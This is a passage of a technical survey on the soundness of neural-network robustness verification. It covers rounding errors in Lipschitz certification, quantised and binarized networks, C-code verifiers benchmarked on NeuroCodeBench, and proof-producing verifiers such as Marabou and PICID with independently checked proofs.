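The argument subtracts both E_centre and E_ball because it converts between the running network's margin and the exact margin twice. It starts with the margin that the running network computed at x and subtracts E_centre to get a lower bound on the exact margin there. It then subtracts L_j · ε to get a lower bound on the exact margin at any x' in the ball, and subtracts E_ball to get a lower bound on the running network's margin at x'.

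At input 1.25, the 32-bit toy network with a bias of 2^24 computes a margin of 1.5. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the ordinary check compares 1.5 with 0.5 and issues the false certificate. In Murray's method, rounding the hidden value adds about 1 to D, and the large numbers in the last layer add about 3 more to E, so the two deductions are about 4 each. Subtracting them leaves a negative number, so the method issues no certificate.

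The two-neuron network with margin 1 − |x| has a margin of 0.8 at x = 0.2. For radius 0.3, the Lipschitz deduction is 0.6 (using the loose constant of 2), and the two rounding deductions total about 5 × 10^−7, so the network passes easily.

### Spectral norms and a 64-bit run

This requires upper limits on the spectral norms, because an underestimate could produce a false certificate. A simple upper limit is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the networks Murray tested, such simple limits were 4 to 16 times too large per hidden layer. Multiplied over all the layers, they were 10^4 to 10^10 times too large, which would have ruled out every certificate.

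Gram iteration gives a tighter upper bound. The spectral norm of AᵀA is the square of A's, so the program repeatedly replaces A with AᵀA, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, and then takes one square root for each replacement. For a 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose true norm is 1, the bound falls from 1.41 to 1.19 after one step and to about 1.0001 after twelve.

Tobler and colleagues did this calculation in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray does the matrix products in 64-bit floating point, bounds their rounding errors with the same dot-product formula, and adds those bounds to the limit. This took 19.5 seconds, and the norms matched the exact ones to about ten significant digits.

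The recurrence for D assumes the worst case in every layer, so D is usually far too large. A user who can run experiments before deployment can reduce D in two ways with a second run in 64-bit arithmetic.

At x itself, the user can measure how far the 32-bit network's last hidden layer is from that of a 64-bit run, which must use exactly the same weights. The 64-bit run also has rounding error, but its worst-case D is tiny. Adding this D to the measured distance gives a valid upper bound on the 32-bit network's deviation at x, and hence a smaller E_centre.

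No single run can measure the deviation over the whole ball, but the 64-bit run also gives the size of the values in each layer at x. To that size, the method adds the 64-bit run's own error and the most the values could grow within the ball, which is ε times the product of the spectral norms so far. The sum replaces the earlier r, which was too large because it was computed as if every layer stretched its input as much as possible. A smaller r lowers the bound on the rounding error in each layer, which makes E_ball smaller.

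### How many certificates the method loses

Murray tested six networks in 32-bit arithmetic, all trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Besides the three image classifiers from the counterexample search, they included two classifiers of handwritten characters (EMNIST) and one for measurements from particle physics (HIGGS). The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version of the check certified:

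| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding bound | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

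The rounding bound eliminates 24 of 9,574 certificates on MNIST and more than half of the certificates on CIFAR-10. The 64-bit measurements restore about half of those lost on CIFAR-10. Measuring only at the centre already raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 30.14%.

The EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the difference. Murray attributes it to the length of the input vector relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the Lipschitz deduction grows with the radius. The input limit ‖x‖ + ε is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding deductions are 1.09 times the Lipschitz deduction for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST.

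Murray had searched ordinary images and found none that refuted a certificate for the three image classifiers as trained. Most of the lost certificates were therefore probably true, and they were lost mainly because the worst-case bound is loose.

Wider layers make the bound looser because each dot product has more terms. On a sample of the HIGGS test data, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With the 64-bit measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

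The method also rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, including those of the networks with large cancelling biases. It certified nothing on those networks at the standard radii. An attacker who inflates the rounding error can therefore make the certifier useless, but cannot obtain a false certificate as long as the network runs as the theory assumes.

The deductions for rounding error eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing, and the program does not run on the CIFAR-10 network because n·u is greater than 1.

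### Comparison with GPUPoly

Murray also ran GPUPoly on the five image classifiers. Murray's tool uses Euclidean distance, while GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel. To make GPUPoly's task no harder, Murray chose a pixel limit small enough that every image GPUPoly had to check was also in the Euclidean ball.

GPUPoly can run entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, and its guarantee is then claimed to cover a 32-bit network. But in this mode its rounding errors build up so much that it certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. Murray therefore built a modified version that analyses in 64-bit arithmetic but widens each product by the rounding error of a 32-bit network. This version ignores most of the error from 32-bit additions and from rounding the input, so it is not sound for a 32-bit network. These omissions can only increase the number of certificates, so the comparison is biased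 in GPUPoly's favour.

The next table shows the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly:

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, modified for 32-bit | GPUPoly, original 32-bit mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
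| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's linear bounds certify more inputs than Murray's Lipschitz check in exact arithmetic, but the Lipschitz check certifies more when both account for rounding error. GPUPoly adds a rounding term to every product in its analysis, and these terms grow as it substitutes bounds through the layers. Murray's method subtracts a single amount from the margin, and that amount grows only with the spectral norms.

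Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU. Computing the spectral norms takes up to another 91 seconds for each image classifier, but this is done only once per network.

The comparison does not show that the Lipschitz method is better in general, because all five networks had the special training that the Lipschitz check needs to be useful. GPUPoly certified most of the test images for the normally trained digit classifier, though in 64-bit arithmetic there would have been almost no rounding error to allow for.

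### Networks and machines outside the theory

Murray's program handles only fully connected networks with ReLU activations. The theory also covers other activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as the absolute value. It excludes sigmoid and tanh, whose computed values are rounded. Convolutions are linear, so the theory probably covers them too, given bounds on their spectral norms. Murray expects that activations with rounding, separate batch-normalisation layers and skip connections would each need one more error term.

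The theory also assumes rounding to nearest with gradual underflow, in which results very close to zero lose precision step by step. Some programs replace such results with zero to save time. TensorFlow does this in 32-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn it off, so Murray ran the networks one operation at a time in NumPy. An extension of the theory allows for replacing these results with zero by raising the absolute error per operation from 2^−150 to 2^−126. Both are so small that the change should hardly affect which inputs pass. The machine-checked proof of the method does not yet include this extension, and it does not cover the Python program that issued the certificates.

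The theory also does not cover fused operations, specialised GPU routines or low-precision accelerators. Some accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, so the errors are much smaller than the 16-bit bound. Murray proposes modelling this directly, which could make it possible to certify networks that run at low precision.

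## Integer networks and verification of the program code

A bound on the rounding error has to allow for more error than usually occurs, so Murray's method loses certificates that are probably true. A verifier that models the running computation exactly needs no such bound. To make this possible, some researchers convert the network to integers, which a computer can add without rounding. Others verify the C program that runs the floating-point network.

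### Arithmetic with few bits

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and the values passed between its layers with integers of a few bits, to save time, memory and power. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a driving computer built for 8-bit networks.

In this model, a neuron multiplies integer inputs by integer weights and adds the products and a bias. It then divides the sum by a power of two, rounds down, and clips the result to a range that starts at 0. The clipping at 0 replaces the ReLU.

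Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the sum does not matter if the register is wide enough. Adding n products of k-bit numbers without overflow takes about 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. For 784 inputs of 8 bits this is 27 bits, and most programs use 32-bit registers.

If the register is too narrow, the result depends on how the machine handles overflow. Suppose a machine computes 100 + 100 − 100 in an 8-bit register, which holds −128 to 127. If it wraps around, 200 becomes −56, and subtracting 100 wraps back to the correct answer, 100. If it saturates, 200 becomes 127 and the answer is 27. Computing 100 − 100 first would give 100, so the order matters again with saturation.

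The verifier also has to model scaling and rounding. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses a small network to show how quantisation changes a prediction. When the second input is 0, class A's score is max(0, 0.9·x − 0.63), where x is the first input, and class B's score is 0.01. The property to verify is that B wins for every x within 0.03 of 0.675. It holds in real arithmetic, because A's highest score over this range is 0.0045, at x = 0.705.

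The 4-bit version multiplies x by 15 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The weight 0.9 becomes 14. Every x in the region becomes 10 or 11, so two cases decide the property:

| Rounded input | Times 14 | Divided by 225, minus 0.63 | A's score after rounding | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | −0.008 | 0 | B |
| 11 | 154 | 0.054 | 0.067 | A |

The quantised network violates the property at x = 0.705, so a certificate for the original network would be false for the quantised one. Whether the property holds also depends on the rounding rule. If the program rounded its inputs down instead, 0.705 would become 10 and the property would hold.

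A quantised network may still use some floating-point arithmetic. In the popular scheme that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen study, the biases and sums stay in floating point. A verifier that assumes integer sums would therefore model a different program.

### Bit-exact verification

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) studied such effects in networks for embedded devices. According to Henzinger and colleagues, Giacobbe et al. built a network that satisfies or violates a property depending on the number of bits, and saw the same dependence in networks from practice. They translated the quantised network into a formula about individual bits and gave it to an SMT solver. The solver does no floating-point arithmetic, so this also removes rounding errors from the verifier.

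The formulas are hard to solve. An ordinary ReLU has two linear pieces, but an 8-bit one is a step function with 256 levels, which the linear programming in MILP verifiers handles poorly. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. However, their proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits. At a fixed width such as 8 bits, running the network is a quick way to check a counterexample, so the problem stays in NP. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why real 8-bit networks take so long to verify.

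Their practical contribution was to compute interval bounds first and remove the cases that cannot occur. They tested this on 6-bit networks with 52,650 parameters. The table gives the percentage of images that the solver decided, where the radius is the number of whole-number steps by which each pixel may change:

| Radius | Digits, earlier encoding | Digits, improved encoding | Clothing, earlier encoding | Clothing, improved encoding |
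|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 50.6 | 87.4 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 7.8 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 74.0 | 2.3 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 55.7 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

The verifier took a median of 5 seconds and a mean of 90 seconds on the digit images it decided. If the pixels have 6 bits like the rest of the network, a radius of four steps is about 0.06 of the brightness scale. This is a small perturbation ball, since MIPVerify decided every test image at radius 0.1 on its real-arithmetic digit classifier.

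### Binarized networks

Verification becomes much faster if the network is binarized, meaning that the values between layers are 0 or 1 and the weights are −1, 0 or 1. Each neuron then only compares a count with a threshold. For example, x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 1 holds exactly when at least two of the statements "x1 is 1", "x2 is 1" and "x3 is 0" are true. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, can work with such conditions directly.

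Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a verifier on this idea. Their networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each sum by fractional constants. The verifier absorbs these constants into the threshold and rounds it to a whole number. The deployed program should use the same thresholds, because if it evaluates the batch normalisation in floating point, rounding could flip the output of a neuron whose sum equals its threshold.

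The inputs also need to become whole numbers, so the network first rounds each pixel to a multiple of a step s. With s = 1/255, an ordinary image keeps all its 256 levels. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to ε, Jia and Rinard suggest s = 2ε. Such changes can then move each pixel to only about two levels, so the solver has far fewer cases to check. Changes of 10^−7, like those in their attack on MIPVerify, have no effect unless a pixel is almost on the border between two levels, in which case the verifier can allow for both.

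Rounding the inputs is not enough if the rest of the network uses floating point, as Murray's false certificates for ordinary image files showed. Some data, such as the particle-physics measurements in HIGGS, have no natural levels to round to.

Jia and Rinard compared binarized networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same architecture. "Proved" is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. The figures are for the smaller of two architectures, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers:

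| Dataset and radius | Binarized: seconds per image | Binarized: proved | Binarized: accuracy | Real-valued: seconds per image | Real-valued: proved | Real-valued: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.016 | 89.29 | 97.44 | 5.47 | 94.33 | 98.68 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.015 | 66.42 | 94.31 | 7.12 | 80.68 | 97.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.027 | 26.13 | 46.58 | 66.08 | 45.93 | 61.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.033 | 18.93 | 37.75 | 60.67 | 20.27 | 40.45 |

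The times may come from different machines, but a difference of several hundred times is too large for that to matter much. The binarized networks are less accurate, especially on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. A larger binarized network recovers some of the lost accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it raised the proved share from 66.42% to 77.59% and still took 0.12 seconds per image.

Much of the speed comes from training the network to be easy to verify. When Jia and Rinard penalised high thresholds during training, the average solving time for a large digit-classification network fell from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds. The network's accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%.

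The verifier can still have bugs, and it uses a modified SAT solver. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof format of standard SAT solvers does not support the counting conditions this solver uses. Without further work, nobody could check its certificates independently.

### Keeping the original network's predictions

Many people quantise a network that they trained, and perhaps verified, in floating point. The old certificate would still apply if the quantised network always predicted the same class as the original. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen enforce this while the network runs. For each class c, they compute a threshold

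d_c = the largest margin with which the quantised network predicts c on any input where the original predicts another class.

If the quantised network predicts class c with a margin above d_c, the original network must also predict c. Otherwise, the program tries a version with more bits, and if no version passes, it runs the original network.

In the 4-bit example, the two networks disagree for x between 0.7 and about 0.711, where the quantised network predicts A with a margin of 0.057. If the second input is always 0, this margin is the threshold for A. At x = 0.8 the margin is 0.123, so the program can return A immediately. At x = 0.75 both networks predict A, but the margin is again 0.057, which does not exceed the threshold, so the program has to use more bits.

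Computing a threshold requires searching all possible inputs to both networks at once. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen encode the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and simplify it by enclosing each staircase between straight lines. This simplification can make the threshold too high but not too low. Their classifiers had either two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The calculation used 32 processor cores and often ran until its 1.5-hour limit.

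The 8-bit thresholds guaranteed agreement with the original network for an average of 54.7% of test inputs, the 12-bit ones for 90.4% and the 16-bit ones for 99.2%. On one digit classifier, the 8-bit threshold guaranteed agreement for only 14% of the images, although the 8-bit network agreed with the original on 98.66%. The whole procedure still reduced the computation needed for multiplication by an estimated average factor of 3.8, based on the number of bits rather than measured time or energy. The device has to store every version of the network.

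Small disagreements can add up when a network makes repeated decisions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between aircraft, using small collision-avoidance networks. With plain 8-bit networks, the aircraft's path differed from the original network's by an average of 72,104 feet, or about 22 kilometres. With the thresholds, the paths were identical, and multiplication took less than a sixth of the computation it took in the original network.

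The guarantee has a gap because the MILP models the original floating-point network in real arithmetic, so it could miss an input on which rounding changes that network's prediction. The MILP could allow for this by including every input where the original network's margin for c is below a bound on its rounding error, instead of below zero. Gurobi also computes the thresholds, subject to its usual tolerances.

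Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried a method that requires less computation, which replaces the higher-precision versions with several low-precision networks trained separately. A prediction counts as consistent if it is guaranteed to match at least one of the corresponding full-precision networks. That network may not be the one the user verified, so the existing certificate does not apply to it. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) describes an alternative that determines in advance the lowest precision at which the winning class stays the same.

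### Verifying the C program

For networks that stay in floating point, there are general verifiers for C programs, which engineers already use on industrial software. These tools model the number formats and the order of operations in the code, so in principle they cover every rounding error.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs. Each program has a property to check, which is true for 450 programs and false for the other 462. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues generated the network code with tools intended for microcontrollers.

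Testing every possible 32-bit input gave the correct answer for properties of single functions. Only 44 of the 57 properties of activation functions hold. For example, SoftSign can decrease as its input increases in 32-bit arithmetic, although a verifier that uses real arithmetic would report a proof that it never does.

They also translated problems from the verification competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. For two properties, none of the eleven counterexamples violated the property in the C program, so they dropped both. The 125 competition properties labelled true are less certain, because the evidence for them comes from real-arithmetic verifiers.

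Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program:

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | False "safe" | False alarms | Timeout | Out of memory | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 482 | 58 | 313 |
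| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 109 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 |

CBMC reports an error when it runs out of time, so some of its 340 errors are timeouts. Across all the tools, only 11% of the results were correct verdicts. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms. Only PeSCo gave false certificates. Ten of its 34 "safe" verdicts were wrong, all for networks that encode logic formulas.

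ESBMC solved the most programs among the tools that made no mistakes. Manino and colleagues all work on ESBMC, but they ran the public competition version unchanged. Some of any tool's correct verdicts may be lucky, because a random guess would be right about half the time.

### Models of the mathematical library

In 180 of the programs, the network calls functions such as tanh or exp from C's mathematical library. A verifier that does not have the code for these functions may reject the program, or assume that the function can return almost any value. That assumption is safe but causes false alarms. Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of two libraries. MUSL is an ordinary C library, and CORE-MATH provides functions that always round correctly. Each cell below gives the number of correct verdicts, false "safe" verdicts and false alarms on all 912 programs:

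| Tool | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 0 / 121 | 354 / 0 / 25 | 375 / 0 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 0 / 82 | 123 / 0 / 5 | 112 / 0 / 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 / 0 | 147 / 0 / 3 | 131 / 0 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 / 0 | 46 / 27 / 18 | 48 / 10 / 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 / 0 | 46 / 0 / 17 | 39 / 0 / 0 |

MUSL removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka. But PeSCo, which had given up on nearly all the programs that call these functions, now attempted more of them and gave 17 additional false certificates. ESBMC solved fewer programs, presumably because it had more code to analyse. DIVINE and UAutomizer returned "unknown" for every program with either library.

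Even a correct verdict obtained this way holds only if the deployed program uses the same library. CBMC's remaining errors also have another cause, because it raised false alarms on 24 of the logic-formula networks, which call no mathematical functions.

### A bug that lasted two years

Manino and colleagues also ran older versions of ESBMC on the benchmark. The 2022 version returned 584 "safe" verdicts, of which 234 were false, and the 2023 version returned 210 false ones. These errors came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for proving that a property holds however many times a loop repeats. The bug was unrelated to floating point, and the developers discovered it only after the first version of the benchmark came out.

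The 2024 version made no errors, but the 2025 version gave ten false "safe" verdicts. The 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 programs, down from 231 in 2025. A user who looked only at the number of solved programs would have preferred the 2022 and 2023 versions.

### Compilers, chips and scale

Verifying the C code does not verify the compiler or the chip. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of floating-point operations and library functions up to each implementation, so the same code can give different results on two machines. For example, a compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. A certificate for the C program also does not cover the same network in PyTorch on a GPU, where the additions may happen in a different order.

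Integer networks are safer in this respect because any correct compiler and chip will compute the same sum, so the user mainly has to check the overflow behaviour and the rounding rule. A faulty compiler could still invalidate a certificate for either an integer or a floating-point network.

Scale is the larger obstacle, particularly for C code. On average, the eight tools gave correct verdicts in 42% of cases on layers with 2 to 10 values, but in less than 10% of cases on every group of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 problems about networks that control simple simulated vehicles, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, and it solved 80. No tool solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities, which have two or three hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons.

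Binarized networks are much faster to verify, but Jia and Rinard's were less accurate and were tested only on small images. The 6-bit networks that Henzinger and colleagues verified had about 50,000 parameters. By contrast, Murray notes that recent work has applied Lipschitz certification, which usually assumes exact arithmetic, to models with billions of parameters.

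## Proofs checked by a second program

Error bounds and exact models of the network address rounding, but a bug can still make the verifier issue false certificates, as the bug in ESBMC did hundreds of times. Most verifiers are too large for anyone to prove their code correct. A verifier can instead write a proof for each certificate, which a much smaller program then checks, so the user no longer has to trust the search that found the proof. SAT and SMT solvers have worked this way for years. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) brought this method to neural networks by adding it to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

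Such a proof has to show that no input in the region is a counterexample.

### Multipliers that produce a contradiction

Marabou assumes that a counterexample exists and looks for a contradiction. When the linear constraints alone don't give one, it splits on the state of a neuron. Repeated splitting produces a tree in which the linear constraints at each leaf have no solution. The proof is a copy of this tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf.

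The multipliers come from Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each inequality by a non-negative number and add the results to get a contradiction, such as −1 ≥ 0. Any such multipliers prove that there is no solution, because a solution would satisfy every inequality and therefore also their weighted sum.

Take the two-neuron network with margin 1 − h1 − h2, at x = 0.2 with radius 0.6. A counterexample is an x' between −0.4 and 0.8 for which h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Splitting on the state of h1 gives two leaves. If h1 is active, then h1 = x' and h2 = 0, which leaves two inequalities (the first is x' ≤ 0.8, rewritten in whole numbers):

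4 − 5x' ≥ 0

x' − 1 ≥ 0

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 5, then adding them, gives −1 ≥ 0. If h1 is inactive, then h2 = −x', and the inequalities are 5x' + 2 ≥ 0 and −x' − 1 ≥ 0. The same multipliers give −3 ≥ 0. Both results are impossible, and the two leaves cover every input, so there is no counterexample.

The checker only has to multiply and add, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers. They can even be slightly wrong. With 4.999 instead of 5, the sum at the first leaf is −0.999 − 0.001x', which is still negative for every x' ≥ 0. The safe bounds of Neumaier and Shcherbina rely on the same principle. A proof also stores the multipliers, so someone else can repeat the calculation.

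The checker itself must not round. Suppose the multipliers in a wrong proof give the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5. Its exact value is 0.5, which is not a contradiction, so a checker that uses exact fractions rejects the proof. A checker that adds from left to right in 64-bit floating point gets −0.5 and accepts it. Exact arithmetic is straightforward here because every floating-point number is a fraction and the check requires no division. With an exact checker, rounding errors in the solver can still invalidate a proof that would otherwise be correct, but they cannot cause a wrong proof to be accepted.

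The checker has to confirm that every leaf ends in a contradiction, that the constraints at the root match the query, and that every split covers both states of the neuron. It would therefore catch a verifier that skips a branch.

Proofs also contain lemmas, because verifiers tighten bounds during the search. Suppose a neuron's input b and output f are both at most 7, and the solver then shows that f is at most 5. Then b is also at most 5, because a ReLU's output is never below its input. Adding up linear constraints cannot produce this step, so the proof records it as a lemma, with multipliers for f ≤ 5 and the name of the rule that leads from f to b. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

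### Results with Marabou

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, making 180 queries. Marabou certified 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Proof checking failed at 77 leaves in 16 of the proofs. Many of the failures came from one query, probably because its equations were numerically unstable.

They then gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that avoids rounding errors. It proved that none of them had a solution, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou had therefore reached the right conclusion at these leaves, and only the multipliers were wrong. A solver like cvc5 would be far too slow for the whole problem. In a later experiment it could not solve a single ACAS Xu query in two hours.

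Writing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them usually took less time than finding them. The true slowdown may be larger, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still said that proof production worked with only some of the tool's features.

These results also depend on the checker being correct. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could accept a wrong proof like the one above.

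### The size of the proofs

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. There may be no general way to avoid this, because if every true property had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

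Memory is the immediate problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) gave Marabou 16 GB for each of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, and it ran out of memory on 57. The average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, including those for lemmas.

Most of the lemmas turned out to be unnecessary. Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it has determined which ones the final contradiction will use. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each leaf and delete the lemmas that the contradiction does not use. They can also delete some that it does use. For example, if the sum at a leaf is at most −2 and deleting a lemma raises that bound by 1, the sum is still at most −1, so the contradiction remains.

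Deleting unused lemmas alone prevented all 57 memory failures, and the number of certified ACAS Xu properties rose from 82 to 107. With both kinds of deletion, the average proof shrank to about 53,000 lists, and the average checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds. On a set of digit classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, checking originally took an average of 1,633 seconds, compared with 1,278 for verification. The smaller proofs took 266 seconds to check, but verification took 24% longer than before.

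### A standard format and an independent checker

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver and replaces Marabou's proof format with Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an existing program, can check these proofs in exact arithmetic. It is much smaller than PICID and comes from a different group, though nobody has proved its code correct. For more assurance, other tools can translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle, and some of these proofs for Rocq. Isabelle and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

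When PICID cannot find valid multipliers for a leaf, it leaves a marked hole in the proof. The table shows what happened to the certificates from its parallel version. The control benchmark consists of networks that help to show that a control system is safe:

| Benchmark | Certificates | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
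| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Control | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Digit classifiers | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Of the 598 certificates, 527 (88%) had a proof that passed Carcara's check. For 54 of the others, PICID had reached its result during preprocessing, before proof production starts. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid, which is true of the proofs that Carcara finished checking.

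Even the valid proofs do not cover preprocessing, which turns the network and the property into the equations at the root of the tree. If PICID misread a layer, as auto_LiRPA did with average pooling, Carcara could confirm a correct proof about the wrong equations.

The proofs exposed one real error. On a control problem, PICID issued a certificate although Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID's proof had holes marking the cases PICID might have solved incorrectly, so a user who accepted only complete proofs would not have been misled.

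PICID is slower than verifiers that write less detailed proofs. NeuralSAT certified 135 of the ACAS Xu properties, averaging 76 seconds, while PICID certified 110, averaging 618 seconds. Duong and Nguyen added proofs to NeuralSAT in 2025, but their checker repeatedly calls an MILP solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. According to Isac and colleagues, this makes the checker prone to the same errors as NeuralSAT. Of the 135 properties NeuralSAT certified, the checker confirmed 58 and ran out of time or memory on 22. The other 55 had no proof.

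The fastest verifiers get much of their speed from bound propagation with linear functions, which is hard to turn into detailed proofs. PICID does not use it, and the largest networks in its tests had 1,024 neurons. GPUPoly, which produces no proofs, has handled networks with about a million neurons.

PICID's proofs describe the network's layers as equations between real numbers, so they apply to the real-arithmetic network. The method could in principle cover rounding too, because FMIPVerify replaces each equation with two inequalities that allow for rounding error, and Farkas' lemma works for any linear inequalities. Binarized networks avoid most of the problem because they only add whole numbers. Isac and colleagues mention a SAT-based verifier for such networks whose proofs can be checked reliably.

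### Verified checkers

The checker can have bugs too, but it may be small enough to verify. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They reason about the same code that runs, and it uses exact arithmetic. An early version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offered several checking modes with different trade-offs between reliability and speed.

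They proved that valid multipliers rule out every solution at a leaf, that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's lemma rules are correct. Imandra proved the lemma rules automatically. The 2024 paper left to future work the final theorem that if the checker accepts a whole tree, no counterexample exists. In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues describe the checker as formally verified but say it is limited to small networks because it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use.

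Desmartin and colleagues tested the Imandra checker on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Marabou needed about 0.92 seconds to solve a query and write the proof, and the C++ checker took 0.05 seconds on average. The Imandra checker took 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker. The researchers attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose for being easy to reason about, so a faster verified checker may be possible.

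Researchers can also verify the verifier itself, but so far only on a tiny scale. In 2026 Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger presented the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, a network verifier written and verified in Rocq. According to the latest version of the PICID paper, it can handle only networks with a few neurons.

### Proving the bounding rules once

Developers of a bound-propagation verifier can instead use ProveSound to prove each bounding rule once, which doesn't slow the verifier down. *ConstraintFlow* reports that a complete set of rules takes a few dozen lines in its language, while existing libraries need thousands. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* describes how the proofs cover networks with any number of layers, each with millions of weights.

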